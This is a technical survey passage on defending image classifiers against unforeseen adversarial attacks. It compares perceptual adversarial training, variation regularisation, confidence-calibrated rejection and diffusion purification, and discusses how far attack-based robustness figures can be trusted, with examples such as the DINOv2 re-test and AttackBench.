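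1. Attack each image in the batch with Fast-LPA, which doesn't search for the best λ and leaves out the final projection. Some results may lie slightly outside the allowed set, which does no harm in training but would make a test invalid.
2. Update the model on the attacked images, using their original labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch.

The network that measures the distance can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the model being trained. In the second case, the distance changes as the model learns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS matches human judgements of visibility better than l_2 distance does even when the network is untrained, so the model being trained can be used to measure distance from the start.

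The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in percentages. The budgets are 8/255 in l_infinity and 1 in l_2, twice the usual for l_2. "All four" is the union accuracy over the four attacks to its left.

| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| l_2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
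| all four attacks, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT with AlexNet beats the model trained on all four attacks and takes about a quarter of the training time. Most of its advantage is against StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels. Under l_infinity attacks it is about 20 points worse than the specialised model, and its clean accuracy is much lower. On ImageNet-100, where the union of attacks also includes a JPEG attack, the best PAT model reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for l_2 training.

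PAT never trains on StAdv or ReColorAdv, but it trains on many of the changes these attacks make. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to l_2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to LPA. The results therefore support training on a broad set of changes more than they show transfer to changes outside that set. A patch is plainly visible, so it falls outside the set, and PAT gives no particular reason to expect robustness to patches.

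The last column shows a more serious weakness. The AlexNet version was trained to withstand perturbations within an LPIPS bound of 1, but it fails on nine out of ten images under LPA with a bound of only 0.5. On ImageNet-100, no model kept more than 2.4% accuracy under LPA.

### Limiting how far the features can move

Another approach is to make the model's internal features change less under any attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, connected this idea to a bound on the loss under an unseen attack. They use a strict definition, in which the unseen perturbation set T contains every perturbation in the set S used in training, plus others. By this definition, many of the attacks used to test PAT were not unseen.

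They split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier that turns features into class scores. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = the average over images x of the maximum over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

This measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses under the two sets. The bound is then

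L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the class scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores.

The features of the most damaging image in T differ from those of the original image by at most the largest distance that T allows, so its loss exceeds the original image's loss by at most ρσ times that distance. The original image also belongs to S, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in S. Averaging over all original images gives the bound.

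A defender who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). The bound becomes useful only if there is an expansion function s, which limits the variation under T by the variation under S:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor that training could produce.

The function s must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. For example, if s(v) = 3v, ρσ = 1 and the variation under the known attack is 0.2, the unseen attack can raise the loss by at most 0.6. Halving the variation under the known attack would halve this limit, even if the defender knows nothing about T.

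Such a function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the clean image, V(h, S) is zero for every model and gives no information about any attack. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists between l_p balls when the features are linear, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. They have no proof for neural networks, but in measurements on 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each of two training norms, the variation under a larger set stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. These measurements covered only l_2 and l_infinity changes, so we don't know whether a similar line exists for patches or snow. They also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under unseen attacks poorly.

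Their training method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to adversarial training. PGD jointly perturbs two copies of each image within S to make their features as different as possible, and the penalty is proportional to the distance it finds. In the main experiments, the features are the final class scores.

For a ResNet-18 with l_2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 0.8% to 34.4%. Union accuracy over all the test attacks rose from 0.3% to 11.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about three points. With l_infinity training, union accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

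The penalty also works with PAT. The next table uses the same four attacks as the one above.

| LPIPS bound in training | Penalty | Clean | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 86.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | yes | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | no | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | yes | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

The second row is probably the most useful, because it comes within three points of plain PAT's best union accuracy and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher.

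The gains under LPA are harder to interpret. Without the penalty, LPA lowered the accuracy of the model in the third row far more than any of the four other attacks. With the penalty, accuracy was 29.4% under the l_infinity attack, slightly lower than under LPA. The model may have become more stable under small perceptual changes, or the attack may have become weaker, because a penalty on differences in the class scores also flattens the surface that LPA climbs. A gradient-free search of the same set would help distinguish these explanations.

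### How these methods compare on ImageNet-UA

Both groups chose their own test attacks. The later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* provides an outside comparison using UA2, the average accuracy over the eight core attacks. The comparison used ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to save computation, so its percentages aren't comparable with the full ImageNet scores.

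| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| l_infinity | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| l_2 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

The l_2 score comes from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 22.6%, so PAT's lead over l_2 training is either 1.2 or 3.6 points. A different choice of eight attacks could easily change a lead that small. Regularisation adds another 3.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

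The same paper tried two other methods on CIFAR-10. PixMix augments the training data by blending photographs with intricate patterns such as fractals. It involves no attacker, and a network trained with PixMix alone scored only 15.0%. Meta noise generation trains a second network to produce the noise that the classifier trains on, and was designed to give robustness to several l_p norms at once. The networks in this table all have the same architecture.

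| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, budget 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| the same, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| l_infinity, budget 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| the same, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| l_infinity, budget 8/255 (separate run) | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| meta noise generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| l_infinity, budget 4/255, with generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

PixMix raises both clean accuracy and UA2, whereas most defences against unseen attacks lower clean accuracy. It adds 7.8 points to UA2 at the smaller training budget and 6.0 at the larger one.

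Meta noise generation beats the l_infinity model it is compared with in the appendix by 11.3 points. The main text reports a much larger gain in UA2, from 21.4% to 51.1%, because its baseline is an l_2 model. That baseline looks wrong, because it was supposedly trained with an l_2 budget of 2, yet its clean accuracy was 95.5%, almost the same as an ordinary network's 95.8%. Meta noise generation gains only about five points over another l_2 model in the paper, which had a budget of 1, a clean accuracy of 82.3% and a UA2 of 45.8%.

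The last row of the table suggests that more data may help as much as a new method. The network in that row used plain l_infinity training on a set of generated images about 1,000 times the size of CIFAR-10, and it matched meta noise generation without any technique aimed at unseen attacks.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

Many developers don't train a network from scratch. They take a backbone, meaning a network that has already learned general features from a large image collection, and fine-tune it on their own smaller data set. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measured how the choices made along the way affect robustness. It covers 40 backbones of 5 to 90 million parameters, six small data sets and two training losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES). It also compares three ways to fine-tune:

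- updating the whole network for 50 epochs
- updating the whole network for 5 epochs
- updating only the final layer for 50 epochs.

All 1,440 models were trained on l_infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. The tests cover 23 types of perturbation. Twelve of these are the four AutoAttack methods applied to three norms, so they search only three perturbation sets, one of which is the l_infinity ball used in training. The other eleven are common corruptions with no attacker. The study includes no patches, few-pixel attacks or optimised weather.

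The best model was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, pre-trained with ordinary supervision on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the six data sets and five test conditions (clean images, the three norms and the corruptions). Convolutional networks came first on all six data sets. TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, and its advantage grew with model size.

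Adversarial pre-training was more useful when less fine-tuning followed. Adversarially pre-trained backbones took the top three places when the developer fine-tuned for only 5 epochs or updated only the last layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth, and the top score overall was more than 50% higher than in either of the other two settings.

Models that did well on one test condition tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. Some of this correlation must reflect general ability, because clean accuracy is one of the five conditions and a better classifier usually does better on all of them.

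The preference for convolutional networks may not extend to the stranger attacks in ImageNet-UA, where an l_infinity-trained transformer did slightly better than a ConvNeXt with the same training budget. Pre-training seems to matter on this benchmark too. Without adversarial training, a ConvNeXt-V2 with 89 million parameters scored 14.9%, about five points more than a first-generation ConvNeXt of the same size. The newer version adds self-supervised pre-training, in which the network learns from images without labels, but it also has a new normalisation layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

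### One model for many attack strengths

An attack can also be unfamiliar because it is stronger or weaker than those in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a single network that adjusts to the attacker's l_infinity budget. The network takes the budget ε as a second input and uses it to rescale its internal features:

new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) × features + B(ε),

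where a small added network computes Γ and B. This adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. In training, the budget varies at random among 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale.

On CIFAR-10, the network had 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for a network of the same design trained only at 8/255. However, Hou and Liu gave their network the correct budget in each test, zero for the clean images and 8/255 for the attacked ones. In practice the defender would have to guess the budget. If the defender sets it to zero and the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy is only 11.7%.

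The defender could also leave the setting at 8/255 permanently. Clean accuracy is then 87.4% and accuracy under attack stays at 45.2%, both still higher than the specialised network's. These figures are the fairest measure of what the method achieves without knowledge of the attacker.

The network also did well at budgets it had not trained on. At 7/255 it kept 51.4%, compared with 48.7% for the network trained at 8/255. But every change of up to 7/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so this tests how well the network handles budgets between those it trained on, rather than robustness to a new kind of attack. The method failed badly in one setting, a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes), where it kept 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialised network.

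In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train several copies of a network on different tasks. One copy might train on clean images, another on l_infinity attacks and a third on l_2 attacks. A shared model slowly averages their parameters, and the copies restart from it at regular intervals so that they don't drift too far apart. Only the shared model is kept at the end. Wang and colleagues report that it transfers well to unseen perturbations, but their theoretical argument concerns the tasks that the copies trained on, so it doesn't explain the transfer.

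### Letting the model refuse to answer

All of these defences try to label attacked images correctly. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the model to have low confidence on attacked images, and reject any image on which its confidence is low. They argue that ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to be confident throughout the training ball, and that there is no sensible way to extend this confidence beyond the ball. Low confidence is easier to extend, because it is reasonable for almost any strange image.

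The training goes as follows:

1. Take half of the images in a batch and find, for each, the l_infinity change within the budget that makes the model most confident in some wrong class.
2. Compute a weight w = (1 − size of the change / budget)^10.
3. Give the correct class a target probability of w, and spread the remaining 1 − w evenly over all the classes.
4. Train on these softened targets, and on the other half of the batch with clean images and ordinary labels.

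With ten classes, an attack that uses a tenth of the budget has w = 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the target for the correct class is about 41%. At half the budget, the target is almost uniform, at about 10% per class. After training, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the model accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

The next table shows percentage error rates on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. Both models were trained on l_infinity changes of up to 0.03, and both can reject images. The l_2 budget is four times the usual one, and the l_1 budget is twice the usual one.

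| Test | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| l_infinity, 0.03 (seen) | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| l_infinity, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| l_2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| l_1, 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| l_0, 10 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| three-pixel border filled with anything | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The method nearly halves the error under the large l_2 attacks and does even better under l_0 attacks. Under l_1 attacks its error is 58.8%, compared with 68.6% for an MSD model trained on smaller l_1 changes. But it is slightly worse than adversarial training at the l_infinity budget used in training, and it hardly works at double that budget. Its low-confidence predictions evidently don't extend in every direction.

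These error rates are not comparable with the robust accuracies of other defences, because an attack counts as successful only if the model accepts the altered image and mislabels it. A rejection counts as a success for the defence, although the user gets no answer. Rejection may be fine for a photo service that can send doubtful uploads to a person, but it is much less useful for a car, which has to respond to the sign in front of it. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can also aim for rejections.

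The method is also hard to test. On a data set of house numbers, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. The best single run produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across all runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the same step raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger increase as a sign that their model is harder to break. It also means that different runs broke different images, so further runs would probably have broken more.

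### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Diffusion purification tries to remove the attack from the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise step by step using a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The classifier receives only the cleaned image. The defender needs no examples of attacks, so in principle the method can work against unforeseen kinds of change.

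The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attacker's pattern, but too much may make the diffusion model draw a different object. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is about eight times the usual l_infinity budget and should drown out a faint pattern. The same noise would do much less to a patch, which can contain large shapes in strong colours that look like part of the scene.

Early tests of diffusion purification overstated its robustness. An attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, which needs a lot of memory, and average the gradients over many draws of the random noise. These tests often approximated the gradients, and later attacks that computed them properly lowered the reported robustness considerably. Like other defences that rely on randomness or very deep computation, purification is prone to gradient masking, so a result is informative only if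 the attack includes the whole purification process.

### Adapting after a new attack appears

A defender can also accept that some attacks will work at first and update the model when they become known. Fine-tuning can be fast, as the E-AT results for l_1 attacks show. But that fine-tuning also reduced the network's l_infinity robustness, so a defender who fine-tunes for each new attack may gradually lose earlier protection.

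In their work on evolving adversaries, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues try to limit this loss by penalising how far an attack can move the model's class scores, much as variation regularisation does. They apply the penalty during initial training to make the model less vulnerable to the next attack, and during later fine-tuning to preserve its existing robustness.

Even training on a known attack doesn't always give good robustness to it, as Wang, Wei and colleagues found with the ImageNet-UA attacks. Adapting to a new attack also requires someone to notice it, collect or recreate examples and retrain the model. The attacker can keep using the attack until the updated model is in place.

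## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

Apart from the certificates, all the robustness figures so far come from attacks, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Researchers have spent years improving l_infinity and l_2 attacks. Attacks for other threat models have had less scrutiny, and an appendix to the ImageNet-UA benchmark gives a reason to worry about them.

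### The DINOv2 re-test

DINOv2, the top model on ImageNet-UA, seemed to keep some accuracy under l_infinity attacks, which is unusual for a model trained without adversarial training. The appendix to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* repeats the l_infinity test with two attacks from AutoAttack, APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) and a targeted version that pushes each image towards particular wrong classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet for the large DINOv2 model and for a ResNet-50 trained against l_infinity attacks.

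| Attack | ResNet-50, 2/255 | ResNet-50, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 8/255 | DINOv2, 2/255 | DINOv2, 4/255 | DINOv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| APGD | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| APGD, then targeted APGD | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 4/255, the stronger attacks lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points and DINOv2's to zero. PGD had therefore missed a successful change for every image on which DINOv2 seemed robust.

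In the PGD results, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 halves the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowers DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. Even a robust model should lose accuracy as the budget grows, so such a small drop suggests that the search is stuck on the same images at every budget.

The paper does not explain why PGD failed. The PGD attack used a fixed step of about 1/255 throughout. On ImageNet, APGD caused most of the drop in accuracy with the ordinary loss, so how it takes steps probably matters more than its objective. But on ImageNet-100, APGD still left DINOv2 with 17.3% accuracy at 4/255, and only the targeted attack reduced it to zero.

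### Are the snow and JPEG scores too high as well?

DINOv2's scores under the eight corruption attacks also come from PGD, so they may be too high. Nobody has shown by how much, because the appendix re-tests only the l_infinity attack, and PGD may still work well on corruptions such as snow even if it fails on pixel changes.

DINOv2's JPEG score looks the most doubtful. DINOv2 has 14.3% accuracy under the JPEG attack, while the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2, Swin and ResNet-50 networks in the same table all have 0.0%. The attack is an l_infinity search over the strengths of the wave patterns in the compressed picture. If a better search reduced the 14.3% to zero and the other seven scores stayed the same, DINOv2's UA2 would fall from 27.7% to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.8% of a transformer trained against l_infinity attacks.

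Someone could run this check without inventing a new attack, because APGD can search the corruption settings in the same way as PGD.

The benchmark's scores vary little across random seeds, but this does not settle how far they can be trusted, because an attack that gets stuck on the same images in every run will give nearly the same wrong score each time. The paper also measured this variation on two ResNet-50 networks and not on DINOv2. The comparison with grid search doesn't settle it either, since beating random guesses is easy.

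### A set where the gap is known

Wasserstein attacks move brightness around the image. The first, from 2019, was PGD with an approximate projection, and it missed many adversarial examples that a later version found. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tested both on a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.005, which lets the attacker move 0.5% of an image's total brightness by one pixel, or half as much by two pixels. The network kept 85.7% accuracy against the 2019 attack with its original settings and 65.6% with settings that Wu, Wang and Yu tuned. It kept 3.4% against their own version, which uses an exact projection.

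The approximate projection pulled points too far inwards. In one check, Wu and colleagues took two random lists of numbers at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 1 around the other. The point was already inside the ball, so it should not have moved, but the approximate method moved it to a distance of 0.36 to 0.56, depending on the settings. An attack applies the projection after every step, so a search with small steps never gets far from the original image.

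The older attack also did not keep pixel values within the valid range, which should have made it look stronger than it was. Wu and colleagues enforced the range and still found far more successful changes.

The snow and JPEG attacks don't share this flaw, because projection onto their settings is exact. But the example shows that a published score for an unusual threat model can be wrong by more than 60 points.

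### How much depends on the choice of attack?

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attack implementations on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The full results are in an earlier paper, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). The implementations cover 20 gradient-based attacks and four norms, and each could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

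The comparison scores each attack against the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. It plots accuracy against budget and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. Let B be the clean accuracy times the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. The score is

(B − area for this attack) / (B − area for all attacks combined).

If B is 9 and the areas are 4.5 and 3, the score is 4.5/6, or 75%. The next table shows the scores of the best and fifth-best attacks on CIFAR-10, each in its best implementation.

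| Norm | Implementations tested | Best attack (%) | Fifth-best attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 6 | 98.4 | 39.3 |
| l_1 | 21 | 93.2 | 70 |
| l_2 | 42 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| l_infinity | 33 | 97.6 | 90.8 |

Any of the top five attacks for l_2 or l_infinity will give a similar result, but for l_0 the choice of attack matters a great deal. The best l_0 attack, σ-zero, scores 98.4% against a standard set by only six implementations, so it may still be far from the true worst case. No attack averaged 100% in any norm.

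The same attack can also perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, l_1-APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version restarts the search five times by default instead of once, and it used up its passes before trying small budgets, so it might do better without a limit on passes. On ImageNet under l_infinity, the original APGD did worse, scoring 39.1% compared with 97.0% for another library's version, which uses a different loss by default.

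An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, which makes some failures easier to spot. One library's version of the BB attack, for example, succeeded only 38% of the time under l_1.

### Why one budget is not enough

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, while minimum-norm attacks such as σ-zero look for the smallest change that causes an error. If the smallest successful change it finds for an image x has size d(x), then

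accuracy at budget ε = the share of images with d(x) > ε,

where a misclassified clean image has d(x) = 0. One run therefore gives a whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each point. The curve is still only an upper bound.

The ranking of two models can reverse along such a curve. Suppose the smallest successful l_2 changes on five images are 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 for model A, and 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 for model B.

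| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 60% |

Model A looks better at the usual budget of 0.5, but it loses all its remaining robustness before the budget reaches 1, while model B loses none between 0.5 and 1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust on the first set and the other is more robust on the second.

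*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) already used robustness curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks, but RobustBench still ranks models at one budget per norm.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, measures how the attack budget affects the rankings of 30 published defences. Under l_2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models move by at least five places as the budget changes. Some movement is inevitable, since models are ranked by clean accuracy when the budget is near zero. But some models also swap places beyond the usual budget. At an l_2 budget of 0.5, the MSD model of Maini and colleagues keeps 58.9% accuracy and a model trained only against l_infinity attacks keeps 70.3%, but the MSD model overtakes the other at larger budgets.

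The paper proposes ranking models by the area under the whole curve, and the MSD model is slightly ahead on this measure. This avoids choosing a budget, but it also rewards robustness to changes so large that they may alter the correct label. For a user who knows roughly what an attacker can do, the part of the curve covering those budgets is more useful.

### What AutoAttack missed

*Adversarial Frontiers* also tests whether an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks can beat AutoAttack. It uses 17 of the 30 models to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks, then tests the ensemble on the other 13. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budgets on 29 of the 30 models for l_2, 20 for l_1 and 13 for l_infinity. On the other 13 models, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for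 l_2 and 0.6 points more for l_1, but 0.2 points less for l_infinity.

The largest gap at these budgets was on an ImageNet model under l_2 attacks, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. So for these three norms, on models with ordinary forms of adversarial training, AutoAttack's figures seem accurate to within a few percentage points.

The l_0 results deserve less confidence. AutoAttack has no l_0 version, so *Adversarial Frontiers* can compare its l_0 ensemble only with the same attacks given more passes. All of these attacks use gradients, and the paper warns that this makes its results unreliable for defences that obscure their gradients. Zhong and Liu's sTRADES model ranks first for l_0 on CIFAR-10, but its gradients are misleading, so its rank may partly reflect the lack of a gradient-free attack.

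The paper also suggests that developers can save computation by rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, since more passes can only lower the new model's curve. This is sensible, but a different attack might lower the established model's curve further.

### What to check in a paper

**Are the attacks varied?** The attack that works best on one model may work worst on another. When Shirian and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet transformer with a total l_1 budget of 20, l_1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images, the older SLIDE on 71.1% and the minimum-norm attack FMN on 76.0%. A good evaluation therefore counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. Sparse-AutoAttack combines three attacks because they fail in different cases. A paper should name the library and settings used for each attack.

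A paper needs to test its defence with both gradient-free and white-box attacks. White-box attacks are often stronger, but a gradient-free attack can expose gradient masking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient-free search alone is often enough to break a defence. For unusual threat models, researchers may have to build the gradient-free attack themselves. If the(threat) corruption is simulated snow, for instance, the attack could change a few snowflakes at a time and keep only the changes that make it more effective.

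Results at several attack budgets help show whether a robustness figure can be trusted. One warning sign is accuracy that stays flat as the budget grows, as DINOv2's does under PGD. Another is any accuracy left at an unlimited budget. A third is an attack that succeeds more often with a smaller set of allowed changes than with a larger set containing it, as happened when Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each colour value.

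**Did anyone adapt an attack to the defence?** A standard ensemble of attacks does not target components specific to a defence, such as the router in a mixture of experts or a purification step. According to Carlini and colleagues, later analysis found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences ineffective.

Outsiders can adapt an attack only if the defence's code runs. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 defence papers that had public code and got the code for 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because they relied on outdated or poorly documented software. They used the working defences to test whether AI agents can design attacks on their own. In the 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 37% of the real-world defences. Those agents used models that are now well behind the best, so authors could probably get a useful adapted attack from an AI agent before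 they publish.
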